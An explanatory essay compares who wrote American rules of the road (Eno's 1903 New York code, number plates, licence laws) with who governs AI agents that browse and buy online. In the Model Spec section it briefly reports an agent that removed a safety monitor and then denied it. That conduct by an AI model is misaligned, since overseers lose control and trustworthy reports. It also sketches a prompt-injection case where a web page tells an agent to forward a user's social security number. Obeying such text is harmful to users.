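# Who wrote the rules of the road, and what that implies for governing AI agents online

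## The kinds of traffic rule, and what an AI agent does online

The rules of the road are the laws, customs and technical standards under which vehicles and people share public streets. In the United States they took shape between the last decades of horse traffic and the 1970s. Police officers, city reformers, motor clubs, insurers, engineers, courts and legislatures supplied most of them. Car manufacturers lobbied and paid for much of the work but drafted less of it. Since 2025, software that can browse, log in and spend money for its users has raised similar questions about what rules it should follow around other people online and who should write them. The companies that build the software have already written some, and websites, payment companies, insurers and public authorities are writing others.

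### Five kinds of rule

The phrase "rules of the road" covers at least five kinds of rule, and a claim about who wrote one kind is often false for another.

Conduct rules cover behaviour in shared space, such as stopping at a red light. A police officer can apply one of these rules without knowing who the driver is, because it depends only on what the driver does.

Admission rules determine which drivers and vehicles may use the road. A driver needs a licence, which the state can refuse or revoke, and a car needs a registration that ties it to an owner. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) groups car registration and the vehicle identification number with the American registers of medical devices, pesticides and securities. She argues that registration comes before most other regulation, because a government cannot regulate things it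 does not know about.

Liability and insurance rules determine who pays after a crash and whether the money is available. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents, describes a recent British version for self-driving cars. Compulsory insurance pays the injured person quickly, and the insurer then recovers the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm, possibly the manufacturer or a software company.

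Shared signs and signals, such as the octagonal stop sign, let people follow conduct rules without having read the traffic code. They work only if a driver from another state understands them the same way at forty miles an hour, so agreeing on a shape matters more than which shape is chosen.

Design rules apply to the machine before anyone drives it. For example, manufacturers must put seat belts in every new car, and a driver cannot break that rule by driving badly.

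The question of who wrote a given rule also needs to be broken down by role. Suppose a motor club calls for a speed limit, a carmaker pays for the committee that studies it, an engineer on the committee drafts the text, and a state legislature passes it. A county sheriff then decides how far over the limit a driver must go before deputies pull the car over. Proposing, paying, drafting, enacting and enforcing are five separate roles, and any of the five parties could be credited with the limit or blamed for it. Proof that an industry paid for a committee does not show that the industry chose the words. A model law that no legislature passes binds nobody, and a statute that no officer enforces has little more effect.

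### What an agent is, and who stands around it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a fairly general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. This is close to Hadfield's wording, and other definitions differ mainly in emphasis. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts language models, the "copilots" that produce text on request, with agents, the "autopilots" that carry out a task with little supervision. Interface treats being an agent as a matter of degree. On its account, a system is more of an agent if it can work from vaguer goals, take a wider range of actions and adapt better when circumstances change. A program that reorders printer ink every month scores low on all three.

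Several parties are involved when an agent does business online. A laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the underlying model. A deploying firm, such as a travel company with a booking assistant, builds a product on the model and offers it to the public. The user instructs the agent. The agent then visits someone else's site, and a bank, usually the one that issued the user's card, pays.

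One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does by training its models and deploying them in ChatGPT. The word "developer" also varies in meaning. OpenAI uses it for the deploying firm, while Interface uses it for everyone on the building side, including the laboratory. Many companies may contribute to one agent by gathering data, training, fine-tuning, or writing the software that connects the model to its tools. Interface groups them together because an injured person may therefore be unable to show whose act caused the harm, which lawyers call the problem of many hands.

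### Two concert tickets for $200

Take a user who opens a deploying firm's app and types an instruction to buy two tickets for Saturday's concert, for at most $200.

Refusing at this point is easy and leaves nobody worse off. The laboratory may have trained the model to decline certain purchases, the deploying firm may have left buying out of the product, and the user may change their mind. The deploying firm can identify the user from the account. The laboratory may be able to identify only the deploying firm, because a model running inside another company's app often cannot detect whether there is a separate end user. There is no action to reverse yet, but the request is ambiguous because the user has not mentioned booking fees.

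For this stage, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), the company's public description of how its models should behave, required the user and agent to share an understanding of the agent's scope, meaning which sub-goals it might pursue, what it might spend, and when it had to stop and ask. OpenAI suggested recording the scope with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope also needed a shutdown timer, and when it ran out, the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope.

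The agent now opens the ticket site. Kolt describes how Operator, the agent OpenAI released in January 2025, did this by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser much as a person does. The site can refuse the visit by blocking the connection, demanding a login or limiting how often anyone reloads the page. Identifying the visitor is harder. If the agent logs in with the user's account, the site has the user's name but may not know that software is using the account, or which laboratory or firm supplied it. Any loss at this stage falls on people who gave the agent no instructions. If the agent reloads the page fifty times a second, the site pays for the traffic and other fans wait longer. This part of the errand most resembles driving, and a conduct rule would be most useful here.

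Next the agent finds two seats at $92 each and puts them on hold. Fees of $11 a ticket bring the total to $206. Under OpenAI's 2025 text the agent had to check with the user, even if it judged that the user would gladly pay the extra $6. The deploying firm can enforce the same limit more bluntly with a spending cap in its own software, which works even if the model misapplies the instruction. The hold is easy to reverse, since the agent can release the seats or the site can let the hold lapse, but until then nobody else can buy them.

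Suppose the agent finds a cheaper pair, at $198 with fees, and goes to pay. Hadfield notes that the agents on offer in mid-2025 could not complete a purchase unless the user typed in a name and card details, which gave the user a last chance to refuse. She points out that the laboratories aim to remove the user from the process. With a stored card, the power to stop the payment passes to the seller and the bank. The bank can decline the payment, but although it knows the cardholder and the merchant, it may not know from an ordinary card payment whether a person or a program placed the order. After payment, the seller can refund the money or the bank can recover it under the card network's dispute rules, but the laboratory can do neither.

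The tickets that arrive are for Sunday, the wrong day. The user has already paid, so they bear the loss first. Whether anyone must compensate them depends on whose mistake it was, and the law has few settled answers. Interface starts from negligence, under which the injured party must usually show that someone failed to take reasonable care. The user may have failed to write a clear instruction, or the builders may have failed to make an agent that copes with an unclear one. The loss is at least a definite sum of money, which makes it easier to prove than many of the harms people attribute to AI. Interface proposes that liability should depend on how much control the user has. On its five-level scale of autonomy, liability stays largely with the user of a closely supervised agent and moves towards the builders as the user's control shrinks. The user would therefore bear the loss if the agent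 had shown the date and waited for approval, but might not if it had bought the tickets overnight with a stored card.

The seller needs to know whether it has a contract, and with whom. Kolt draws on the common law of agency, which covers one person (the agent) acting for another (the principal), and in which much depends on what the principal authorised. This law fits AI agents imperfectly, because the standard American definition of agency requires the agent to consent to act, and it is not obvious what would count as consent from software. Hadfield calls it the "glib answer" that the user is the contracting party, since people who deal with an agent may have no way of finding its user.

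That worry looks overstated for concert tickets, since a payment card has a holder and the seller can ask for a name. It applies more strongly to an example that Kolt and Hadfield both borrow from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. A user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The agent might sign supply contracts, rent warehouse space and hire people. An unpaid supplier would need a name and address to sue, which is why Hadfield wants a public register of agents.

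### What the laboratories already decide

Laboratories govern agents through two sorts of document. Usage policies are terms for customers, and the penalty for breaking them is mostly exclusion. OpenAI warned in its *Usage policies* (2025), since replaced, that offenders might lose access to its systems. According to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and covers everyone who submits inputs to its products. It prohibits some uses outright for all users, adds duties in fields such as finance, law and medicine, where a qualified person must review the model's recommendations, and has further guidelines for agents. Exclusion is a much weaker penalty than suspension of a driving licence, which applies to every make of car, because a customer banned by one laboratory can open an account with another.

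Behaviour specifications describe how the model itself should act, and laboratories put them into effect through training. OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their literal instructions. The new edition has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within what is left. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that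 developers and users can change.

One company, OpenAI, therefore holds all five rule-making roles, although it invites the public to say where they disagree. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends this arrangement by arguing that training a model to choose which instructions to obey, based on the company's own view of what is good for society, would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Having the model defer to users and developers is meant to avoid this.

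The ticket site, the bank and the other fans have no place in this chain of command. The 2025 edition ranked instructions by source, from OpenAI's fixed rules down through developers and users, with web pages and other tool output at the bottom under the label "No Authority". The reason was security, since a thief can hide a line in a web page telling the agent to search the user's email for a social security number and forward it, and a model that obeyed web pages would do so. But the same ranking applies to an honest notice on a ticket site telling automated buyers to leave. The agent may treat the notice as information but not as an order, although OpenAI did tell its models to consider the likely wishes of third parties and not to break the law. The agent also would not report a user who ignored the notice, because OpenAI ruled out models acting as enforcers of law or morality.

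Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the previous one and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. One change directly concerns outsiders. The 2025 edition required models to limit the side effects of their actions, with ticket purchases among its examples, and to prefer methods that disrupted non-users as little as possible. This was a root rule, which users could not override, until OpenAI moved it to a lower level in October 2026 and let them do so. Mowshowitz regretted the change but relayed an AI model's view that it makes little practical difference, given what users could do before. Even if that view is right, a ticket site that had relied on the old rule had no vote on the change and no contract it could use to challenge it.

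OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Constantin notes that a week before the new edition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

A merchant can form a direct relationship with the laboratory by joining its shopping service, on the laboratory's terms. Under OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), the company sets the standards for products and sellers and may remove either "for any reason". Hadfield points out that all such private schemes can settle matters only between the people who have joined them. A seller outside the scheme can still refuse the agent access to its site. It can also sue for harm if it can work out whom to sue, because tort law does not require a contract between the parties.

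## Custom, police and the first city traffic codes, to 1923

### Keeping to one side

People kept to one side of the road long before there were cars, and usually before any legislature required it. In colonial America they kept right. *On The Right Side of the Road* (Weingroff, 2023) reports that Albert Rose, the unofficial historian of the US Bureau of Public Roads, attributed the habit to guns and wagons. A traveller who carried a gun in the crook of the left arm could keep right and still be ready for a stranger. The drivers of Conestoga wagons, heavy freight wagons that appeared in Pennsylvania around 1750, rode the left rear horse or walked on that side, so keeping right let them watch the gap as another wagon passed.

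Statutes came later. Pennsylvania wrote right-hand travel into the charter of one turnpike in 1792, New York applied it to all public highways in 1804, and by the Civil War drivers in every state kept right. Carmakers inherited the rule and were slow to design for it. Most American cars built before 1910 had the driver's seat on the right, next to the kerb. Ford put the driver on the left in the Model T, and other manufacturers did the same only after that car succeeded.

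British drivers settled on the left. In 1722, to clear jams on London Bridge, the City of London ordered carts entering the City to keep to the west side and carts leaving it to keep to the east, so that both kept left. The web page *Thompson's Map of 1822* reprints the order from Thomas Allen's 1839 history of London. Three men had to stand at the ends of the bridge every day and take offenders before a justice of the peace. The governors of the charity school Christ's Hospital, the residents of the ward and the bridge-masters each supplied one.

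Under the *Highway Act 1835*, a driver who failed to keep left faced a fine of 20 shillings, or 40 if the driver owned the vehicle. Commercial Motor, a trade magazine, describes the custom of keeping left as far older than the Act, and notes that a driver broke the law only by failing to make way for someone approaching or overtaking.

Sailors needed a similar rule once steamships could meet head-on in any wind. Trinity House, the body that ran England's lighthouses, drew up steering rules for steamships in 1840, and Parliament enacted them in 1846. The Board of Trade, a British government department, agreed on a fuller set with France in 1863, and more than thirty maritime countries soon adopted it. Under these rules, two steamships meeting head-on each turned right and passed left side to left side. If their paths crossed, the ship with the other on its right gave way.

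### Why a speed limit needs police

M. G. Lay, a historian of roads whom Weingroff quotes, found no technical reason to prefer either side of the road. Drivers only need to agree on one. The table below gives invented scores for how well two drivers, A and B, fare when they meet head-on, with A's score first in each cell.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
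| **A keeps left** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to keep right, A does best by keeping right too, even if no officer is watching, because breaking the rule would hurt A as much as B. With these scores, A should keep right whenever A thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. The rule therefore works once drivers know it and believe that other drivers know it.

Speeding is different because the driver gets all the benefit of the time saved, while other people bear much of the added danger.

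| | B keeps to the limit | B speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A speeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by speeding, getting 4 instead of 3 if B obeys the limit and 1 instead of 0 if B speeds. B is in the same position, so both speed and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by obeying. Telling them the limit doesn't change this. An expected fine of more than one point would, but if the police catch only one speeder in twenty, the fine itself must be more than 20 points.

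Britain once dealt with this by making the owners of steam traction engines supply the enforcement. These engines hauled waggons, decades before Britain had a car industry to consult. The *Locomotive Act 1861* required a crew of at least two. Parliament raised the number to three in 1865, and one of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, according to the text quoted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*. The crew also had to stop if anyone with an oncoming horse held up a hand. Grace's Guide's *1865 Locomotive Act* gives the speed limits as 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and adds that the flagman held the engine to a walking pace. Owners thus paid an extra wage on every journey to enforce the speed limit on their own engines. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag in England and let the walker stay only 20 yards ahead. The *Locomotives on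 Highways Act 1896* then freed most vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions.

On real streets, drivers are sometimes more tempted to leave the right side than the first table suggests. A driver turning left at a corner that looks empty can save a few seconds by cutting across the wrong side. William Phelps Eno, who drafted New York's first traffic code, thought this common. In *Street Traffic Regulation*, Eno (1909) blamed most motor accidents in cities on driving on the wrong side, crossing the street diagonally and cutting corners, rather than on speeding, and he wanted severe punishment for all three.

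### How New York got a traffic code

Eno (1858–1945) came from a New York real-estate family and worked in his father's office from 1884 to 1898. He distrusted cars and never drove one, according to *History of William Phelps Eno*, a short biography from the Eno Center for Transportation, which he founded. In *The Story of Highway Traffic Control*, Eno (1939) traced his interest in traffic to a carriage ride at age seven, when he and his mother sat in a jam on Broadway for half an hour. He recalled that a dozen vehicles could block the street because neither the drivers nor the police knew what to do.

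William Phelps Eno's article "Reform in Our Street Traffic Most Urgently Needed" came out on 20 January 1900 in *The Rider and Driver*, a small magazine for horse owners. He followed it with a set of proposed rules, and in 1902 he sent a pamphlet to New York's police and fire stations with a slip for the men to sign if they agreed. Nearly all of them signed. The police commissioner refused to meet him, saying that the department enforced laws but did not write them.

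The next commissioner, General Francis Greene, was more willing, but Eno first tried the Board of Aldermen, the city's legislature. He had an ordinance introduced in February 1903 and found that one alderman was promoting a rival draft, which Eno considered a muddled copy of his own. When the board stalled, he read the city charter and concluded that the police already had the power they needed. Section 315 made it their duty to regulate "the movement of teams and vehicles in streets". Greene said at first that he lacked the authority to sign Eno's rules, but he signed them after Eno showed him the section.

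The police issued the rules on 30 October 1903 as a folder called *Rules for Driving*. Greene had struggled to find enough money to repair the police horses' harness and had none for printing, so Eno paid. Eno gave the size of the first order as 70,000 copies in his 1909 book and 100,000 in his 1939 book.

The aldermen still passed their colleague's ordinance on 14 December 1903, after dropping some of the clauses that Eno and the police had objected to most. Eno thought it was too complicated to teach anyone how to drive, though useful for punishing people who broke the police rules. Eno proposed, drafted and paid for the folder, the police adopted and enforced it, and the city's legislators enacted a different text. Carmakers play no part in Eno's own account of these years. He was not modest, but he also printed a 1909 letter in which Greene credited him with starting the plan.

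### What the rules required

Under the 1903 folder, slow vehicles kept near the right-hand kerb and left the middle of the street to faster ones. Drivers passed oncoming vehicles on the right and overtook on the left. A driver turning left had to go round the centre of the intersection. Except at cab and truck stands, drivers could stop only with the right side of the vehicle to the kerb. They had to raise a whip or hand before slowing down.

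Fire engines and ambulances went ahead of other traffic, and streetcars had priority on their own tracks between cross streets. Otherwise, vehicles going north or south had priority over those going east or west. Eno designed that rule for Manhattan's long, narrow shape and advised other cities to leave it out or replace it.

The folder's only instruction on speed was to stay within the law and go no faster than was safe. The ordinance set the limits at 8 miles an hour in built-up streets and 15 where the buildings stood at least 100 feet apart. The aldermen also banned trick riding on bicycles and, like Parliament in 1865, required motorists to stop when the driver of a restive horse raised a hand.

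Eno's own books show that New York adopted the code in 1903. Some popular accounts say 1909, including the Eno Center for Transportation's *The Rules of the Road* (2015), but that is the date of a revision. A new commissioner stopped issuing the folder in 1904, and Eno needed about four years to get it back into use. The police issued an enlarged version in early 1908 and revised it again on 8 February 1909, a few months before Eno published his first book.

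Eno's claim that the folder was the first police traffic code in the world is harder to accept, because police in Sydney were already applying traffic regulations in July 1903. Alfred Edward, the city's superintendent of traffic, enclosed them in a letter that month, which Eno reprinted. Edward described them as very much like Eno's draft, and Eno later borrowed from them for the New York rules.

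### Teaching drivers or arresting them

Eno expected most of the benefit to come from telling people the rules. He sorted drivers into four groups by whether they knew the rules and whether they were willing to obey them. He thought the largest group by far was drivers who would obey the rules but didn't know them. Once they learned the rules, he expected them to object when others broke them, and so do some of the policing themselves.

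Eno took London as his model. Drivers there knew the customs of the road and needed police mainly at busy crossings. In Paris, traffic fell into confusion wherever no officer was nearby. Eno compared the Paris method to putting an instructor behind each of eight people to push them through a dance they had never heard of.

This reasoning fits the keep-right table well and the speeding table badly, since a driver who speeds usually knows the limit. In *The Science of Highway Traffic Regulation*, Eno (1920) nevertheless estimated that the value of traffic regulations was perhaps 95 per cent education and 5 per cent enforcement. New York's staffing suggests a larger role for the police. At the end of 1908 the city had 743 officers on traffic duty, about 7.5 per cent of the force. Eno could answer that drivers had been without the folder for most of the previous four years, but officers at crossings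 also decide whose turn it is to go, which drivers cannot learn in advance from a folder. The 1909 rules had officers signal this by whistle, with one blast to let east–west traffic go and two for north–south.

### Who had a right to the street

Pedestrians had an older claim to the street than motorists. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, the historian Peter Norton describes a legal tradition in which all travellers had equal rights and nobody could use the street at the expense of others. Before 1920, American pedestrians crossed wherever they liked and let their children play in the roadway.

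Street users had equal rights but different duties of care. In 1913 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, treated it as "common knowledge" that cars were big and heavy enough to be a serious danger, so motorists had the main responsibility for keeping the streets safe.

Bruce Cobb, a New York magistrate, defended this position in 1919 against the idea of confining pedestrians to street corners and marked crossings, which he feared would give selfish drivers "too great a sense of proprietorship in the highway". He held drivers responsible even for the safety of someone who darted diagonally across a busy street. His argument concerned control of the road as well as accidents, because a rule that keeps people out of the roadway for their own protection also gives the space to those who remain in it.

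Other courts took a similar view. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule requiring pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert complained in 1923 that the average juror made the car owner pay, whoever had caused the accident. That same year a New York traffic court judge explained that driving was a privilege the state could restrict or withdraw, not an inherent right. The driver's licence is based on the same principle. Much of Norton's evidence comes from judges' remarks and press reports, so it is a more reliable guide to attitudes than to how often injured pedestrians won their cases.

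Police who tried to move pedestrians had little success. In Kansas City, women told officers to stand aside and, in one incident, hit them with parasols.

Norton credits the shift in favour of cars to "motordom", the name that car manufacturers, dealers and motor clubs used for themselves in the 1920s. The New York police had backed the idea that the roadway was mainly for vehicles well before the car industry organised to promote it. In the 1909 folder, Eno, who preferred horses to cars, described roadbeds as "primarily intended for vehicles", while affirming that pedestrians had the right to cross them in safety. He asked people to look before stepping off the kerb and to cross at right angles, partly to spare the horses that drivers had to rein in suddenly. Unlike the rules for drivers, these were requests, but a model ordinance of 1928 later turned similar advice into legal restrictions.

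### Copies, departures and the cost to drivers

Eno wanted every city to use the same text, and some used his. New Haven had his rules in force by June 1909, and Paris officially adopted them on 10 July 1912. Boston sent two committee members to New York to consult him, and they agreed to adopt the New York rules unchanged before trying to improve them. About a month later he received many pages of Boston's own rules, which he thought would confuse drivers more than help them. State legislatures also wrote traffic acts, and Eno complained that these usually ended up "befuddling the situation".

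These differences could cause collisions when drivers crossed city boundaries. A driver used to New York's rules would expect cross traffic to wait while they drove north, but in a town without that rule, a driver coming from the side had no reason to wait. Both could follow the rules they knew and still collide, which is a −10 outcome in the first table.

Drivers who broke the rules also risked arrest, and New York did not accept ignorance of the rules as an excuse. Eno accused police chiefs of ordering mass arrests to hide their failure to hand out copies of the rules. An arrest took both the driver and the officer off the street, and often left an employer without a delivery. Eno wanted officers to take the driver's name and address and send a summons later, but it was doubtful whether the New York police had the legal power to enforce one.

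In May 1919 the Highways Transport Committee of the Council of National Defense, a wartime federal body, adopted a standard code for the whole country. Eno chaired its advisory committee. The printed version had a blank space at the top for the name of the town, city or state, but the committee could not require any of them to use the code.

Eno proposed two ways round this. One was for Congress to pass a traffic act covering post roads, the roads that carried the mail. Vehicles that did not comply could not use those roads, so the act would in practice apply nationally without, he argued, interfering with the rights of the states. The other was for each town to repeal its own traffic ordinances and authorise its police to enforce the standard code. A committee in Washington would then have drafted local traffic rules in place of elected councils, though any later council could have taken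 that power back. Eno had little regard for councils, and in 1909 he had suggested replacing New York's Board of Aldermen with a commission of five men "of high grade".

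## Number plates and driver's licences, 1893 to the 1950s

Eno's plan to send drivers a summons instead of arresting them depended on drivers stopping and giving their real names. A motorist who knocked someone down could be streets away before an officer arrived, and witnesses might remember only the colour of the car. Governments responded by requiring owners to display a number on each car and keeping a register of the owners. Driver's licences were introduced at about the same time, but for years drivers in most places could get one without showing that they could drive.

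### Who asked for plates

The Paris police issued an ordinance on 14 August 1893, without waiting for a legislature, that required every motor vehicle to carry a metal plate with the owner's name, address and an official number, and every driver to have a certificate of competence. American cities required registration and plates before the states did, according to *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022). New York began state registration in 1901, when owners put their own initials on the back of the car. The United States had only 14,800 registered vehicles that year, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025). Ontario followed in 1903, five years after the first cars arrived there.

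Britain's Motor Car Act 1903 made owners register their cars with the local council and display the number. Drivers had to buy a licence but did not have to pass a test until 1935. In return for the plates, the Act raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour.

In Massachusetts, Henry Lee Higginson, the banker who founded the Boston Symphony Orchestra, petitioned against speeding near his estate, and the state began registering cars in 1903.

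Car owners grumbled about registration but helped write the rules for it. Pinski (2022), in *Right or Privilege?*, a history of the driver's licence in California, explains that early owners knew cities had banned an earlier steam-powered car and preferred to work with officials on rules they could tolerate. According to one newspaper headline she reproduces, owners had directed the drafting of a bill that people thought was hostile to them. In another, California's secretary of state, Curry, "stirs wrath" among owners.

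### What a plate does

By 1931 Americans had registered 25.8 million vehicles, and every state kept a register. *Uniform Traffic Laws*, a pamphlet from about 1932 by the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, lists three purposes for registration: identifying the people involved in accidents and violations, tracing stolen cars, and raising money from fees. US Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had convened the National Conference, often called the Hoover conference, in 1924.

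Suppose a car hits a cyclist and drives off. A witness reads the number plate, and the police look it up in the register and find the owner's name and address. They have someone to question, and the cyclist may have someone to sue. Hadfield's proposed register of AI agents is meant to link an agent to a person or company in the same way.

However, the owner may not have been driving. If the owner blames an unnamed friend, the police may be unable to charge anyone even though they have found the right car. By 1929 New York, Michigan and Iowa had partly addressed this problem by making owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drove with their permission. The cyclist could then recover money without proving who was driving, though a criminal conviction would still require that proof.

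Plates were a poor defence against theft, since a thief could take them off and they changed every year. The conference wanted states to index cars by their engine and serial numbers and to issue a certificate of title, a proof of ownership that passed to the buyer at each sale. Pennsylvania had required certificates since 1923. In the first ten months of 1931 its residents reported 3,757 stolen vehicles and the police recovered 2,791. The state's motor vehicle department said theft insurance premiums had fallen by 30 to 35 per cent since the law took effect.

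Only half the states had title laws, though. A thief could drive a Pennsylvania car to a state without a title law and sell it with a fake bill of sale. Pennsylvania's officials complained that thieves would have somewhere to sell stolen cars until all 48 states used the same system.

### Licences first, tests later

Massachusetts tested chauffeurs (people who drove for a living) from 1907, but did not test all new drivers until 1920. Rhode Island began testing drivers in 1908 and California in 1927. New Jersey required licences from 1906. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* dates New Jersey's first tests to 1908, but Harold Hoffman, the state motor vehicle commissioner whose department ran them, gave the year as 1913.

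The delay also occurred outside America. Queensland issued its first licences in 1910 in response to the state's first recorded road death, but did not require private drivers to hold one until 1922.

In 1926 only ten American states examined all new drivers. By about 1932 the District of Columbia and 21 states did, still fewer than half of the states. In six of the 21, local officials gave the test with little or no state supervision. Every state required a licence from 1954 and an examination from 1959, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Licensing*.

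Hoffman described the New Jersey test in the early 1930s. Applicants drove on the road with an inspector, had their eyes checked and answered about ten written questions, which they could prepare for using a printed questionnaire. They needed only 30 per cent of normal vision, but in one year the state rejected 4,832 people who had less.

The conference reported that about a quarter of applicants in the states that tested failed at the first attempt. Half of those didn't know the traffic laws well enough and the other half couldn't drive safely. Most passed later, and only about 3 per cent of all applicants failed for good.

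Farming families objected to a minimum age of 16, since their children drove to school and into the village. Other opponents saw the fee as another tax on motorists, or feared that a single commissioner would have too much power. Some also worried that licensing would put people off buying cars, but the carmakers' trade association, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, argued that fear of accidents among unlicensed drivers deterred more buyers than a test would.

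Opinion also split by region. In *Shall We Go All the Way?*, Barber (1928), who directed the Hoover conference, doubted that anyone in the Northeast wanted to abolish the test. In the Middle West he found people who opposed licensing altogether, and others who would accept a simple list of drivers from which the state could strike bad ones. He compared the list to locking the barn after the horse had gone, because the state would have to wait for an accident before acting.

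### The model licence act of 1926

The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety offered the states a model licence act as part of its Uniform Vehicle Code, whose legislative draftsman was a lawyer for a California motor club. Its *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926) summarises the proposed terms. Private drivers would have to be at least 16, chauffeurs 18 and drivers of public passenger vehicles 21. A parent, guardian or employer would have to sign a minor's application and would be jointly liable for damage the minor caused by negligent driving.

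The state's motor vehicle department had to examine every new applicant, but it could excuse people who had already driven satisfactorily in the state for a year. Stark (1929) explained in *Licensing Operators and Chauffeurs*, an official set of notes on the act, that testing everyone would have caused hardship and resentment among experienced drivers and cost the state a great deal. The act therefore phased in tests one generation of drivers at a time, and a careless driver with a clean enough record could keep driving without ever taking one.

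Courts could recommend a suspension, but the department decided. If it thought a driver was dangerous, it could suspend the licence at once, before any conviction, but then had to offer a hearing in the driver's home county. A suspension lasted a year at most, after which the driver got the licence back. Revocation cancelled the licence, and the driver had to wait at least a year before applying and taking the test again.

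Revocation was mandatory for six serious offences, and neither the court nor the department had any discretion. Stark explained that this protected officials from people who might use their influence to save a friend's licence. Drivers could appeal against other revocations in court. Anyone caught driving with a suspended or revoked licence faced two days to six months in jail.

States had to recognise each other's licences. Drivers from a state that issued none could still visit for up to 30 days a year in their own cars if they were at least 16. This let some untested drivers in, but Stark thought free movement between states was worth the risk. He also thought licensing laws didn't need to match as closely as the rules of the road.

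### Did licensing save lives?

The conference campaigned for the act with statistics, which appear to have worked. William Stevens, who ran Iowa's motor vehicle department, believed that results from other states did more than anything else to get Iowa's licence law passed.

The main evidence was a study by the National Safety Council, which also helped to finance the conference. It covered 1916 to 1926 and used Census Bureau figures from 32 states. Seven of them had a central department that examined new drivers: California, Connecticut, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania. The council estimated how many people would have died in each of the seven if deaths there had followed the trend in states without licence laws. Actual deaths were 4 to 31 per cent lower than the estimates. A few days after giving those figures, Barber (1928) put the range at 4 to 32 per cent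 and the average at 20 per cent in *The Uniform Vehicle Code and the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance*.

A state could do well on this measure while its roads became deadlier. Suppose 100 people a year died in a state before its licence law, and deaths then doubled in states without such a law. The estimate for the licensing state without its law would be 200 deaths. If 160 people actually died there, the result would count as a 20 per cent improvement due to the law, although deaths had risen by 60 per cent.

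Arizona Highways' *Protecting Our Highways by Licensing Our Drivers* reported that later updates raised the average from 20 per cent in 1926 to 29 per cent in 1929 and 31 per cent in 1931. The study had compared trends in deaths, which the magazine described correctly. The conference's pamphlet simplified this, stating that licensing states had fatality rates 31 per cent lower than other states and, in one place, that they had 31 per cent fewer accidents for their size.

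The conference also published regional figures. Nearly all the northeastern states tested drivers, while most of the midwestern and southern states in the comparison did not. The table combines Barber's figures for 1920 to 1926 with those in the later pamphlet, which covers slightly different groups of states. The change in deaths per vehicle is calculated from the other two columns.

| Region and period | Deaths | Registered vehicles | Deaths per vehicle |
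|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, 1920–26 | +64% | +158% | −36% |
| Middle West, 1920–26 | +100% | +126% | −12% |
| South, 1920–26 | +230% | +194% | +12% |
| Northeast, 1920–31 | +128.5% | +222% | −29% |
| Middle West, 1920–31 | +216% | +157% | +23% |
| South, 1920–31 | +403% | +229% | +53% |

The Northeast did best in both periods, and its lead grew, but the table suggests this was because deaths per vehicle rose faster in the other regions. In the Northeast, they were 36 per cent below their 1920 level in 1926 but only 29 per cent below it in 1931, so they had probably risen there too. The conference nevertheless took the growing lead as proof that a licence law goes on improving safety year after year.

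These comparisons prove little about licensing, because the states chose whether to adopt it. The northeastern states had dealt with heavy traffic the longest, and Barber acknowledged that the South had fewer large cities and fewer good roads. Crowded city streets slow cars down, which makes a collision less likely to kill. A state worried enough about accidents to pass a licence law may also have hired more traffic police or repaired its worst corners. And if it passed the law after an unusually bad year, deaths would probably have fallen somewhat without it.

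The Safety Council compared each state with its own past, which removes some of these problems. But the comparison is sound only if, without the law, deaths in Massachusetts would have followed the same path as deaths in states with newer traffic and worse roads. Driver tests also cannot explain California's good record if the state began testing in 1927, because the study ended in 1926.

William J. Cox, an engineer, tried to allow for such differences with a formula he published in 1927. It predicted a motorist's accident risk in a city from its population, street mileage and other features, and he checked it against insurance claims. Cities in states with modern motor laws had about 25 per cent less risk than cities elsewhere. For Massachusetts he put the saving at $16 million a year, against about $1 million to run the motor vehicle department. This is better evidence than the regional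 figures, but "modern motor laws" included the department, its accident records and its power to suspend, as well as the test. Cox's result cannot show how much of the difference came from each.

The failure rates are more convincing, though they don't show how many lives the tests saved. A quarter of applicants couldn't drive safely or didn't know the rules, and most of them had to learn before the state let them drive alone. This very likely prevented some deaths. As Barber admitted, a driving test could do much less about skilled drivers who took risks. For those drivers, the states relied on suspending their licences.

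### From reckless driving to unpaid debts

The conference considered fines generally ineffective but thought the loss of a licence was a very successful deterrent. It cited officials' experience but no figures. More than twenty years later, in *Highway Safety Liability Legislation* (1954), a lawyer for the American Automobile Association complained that the deterrent effect of civil penalties on dangerous driving was "almost never analyzed and explained".

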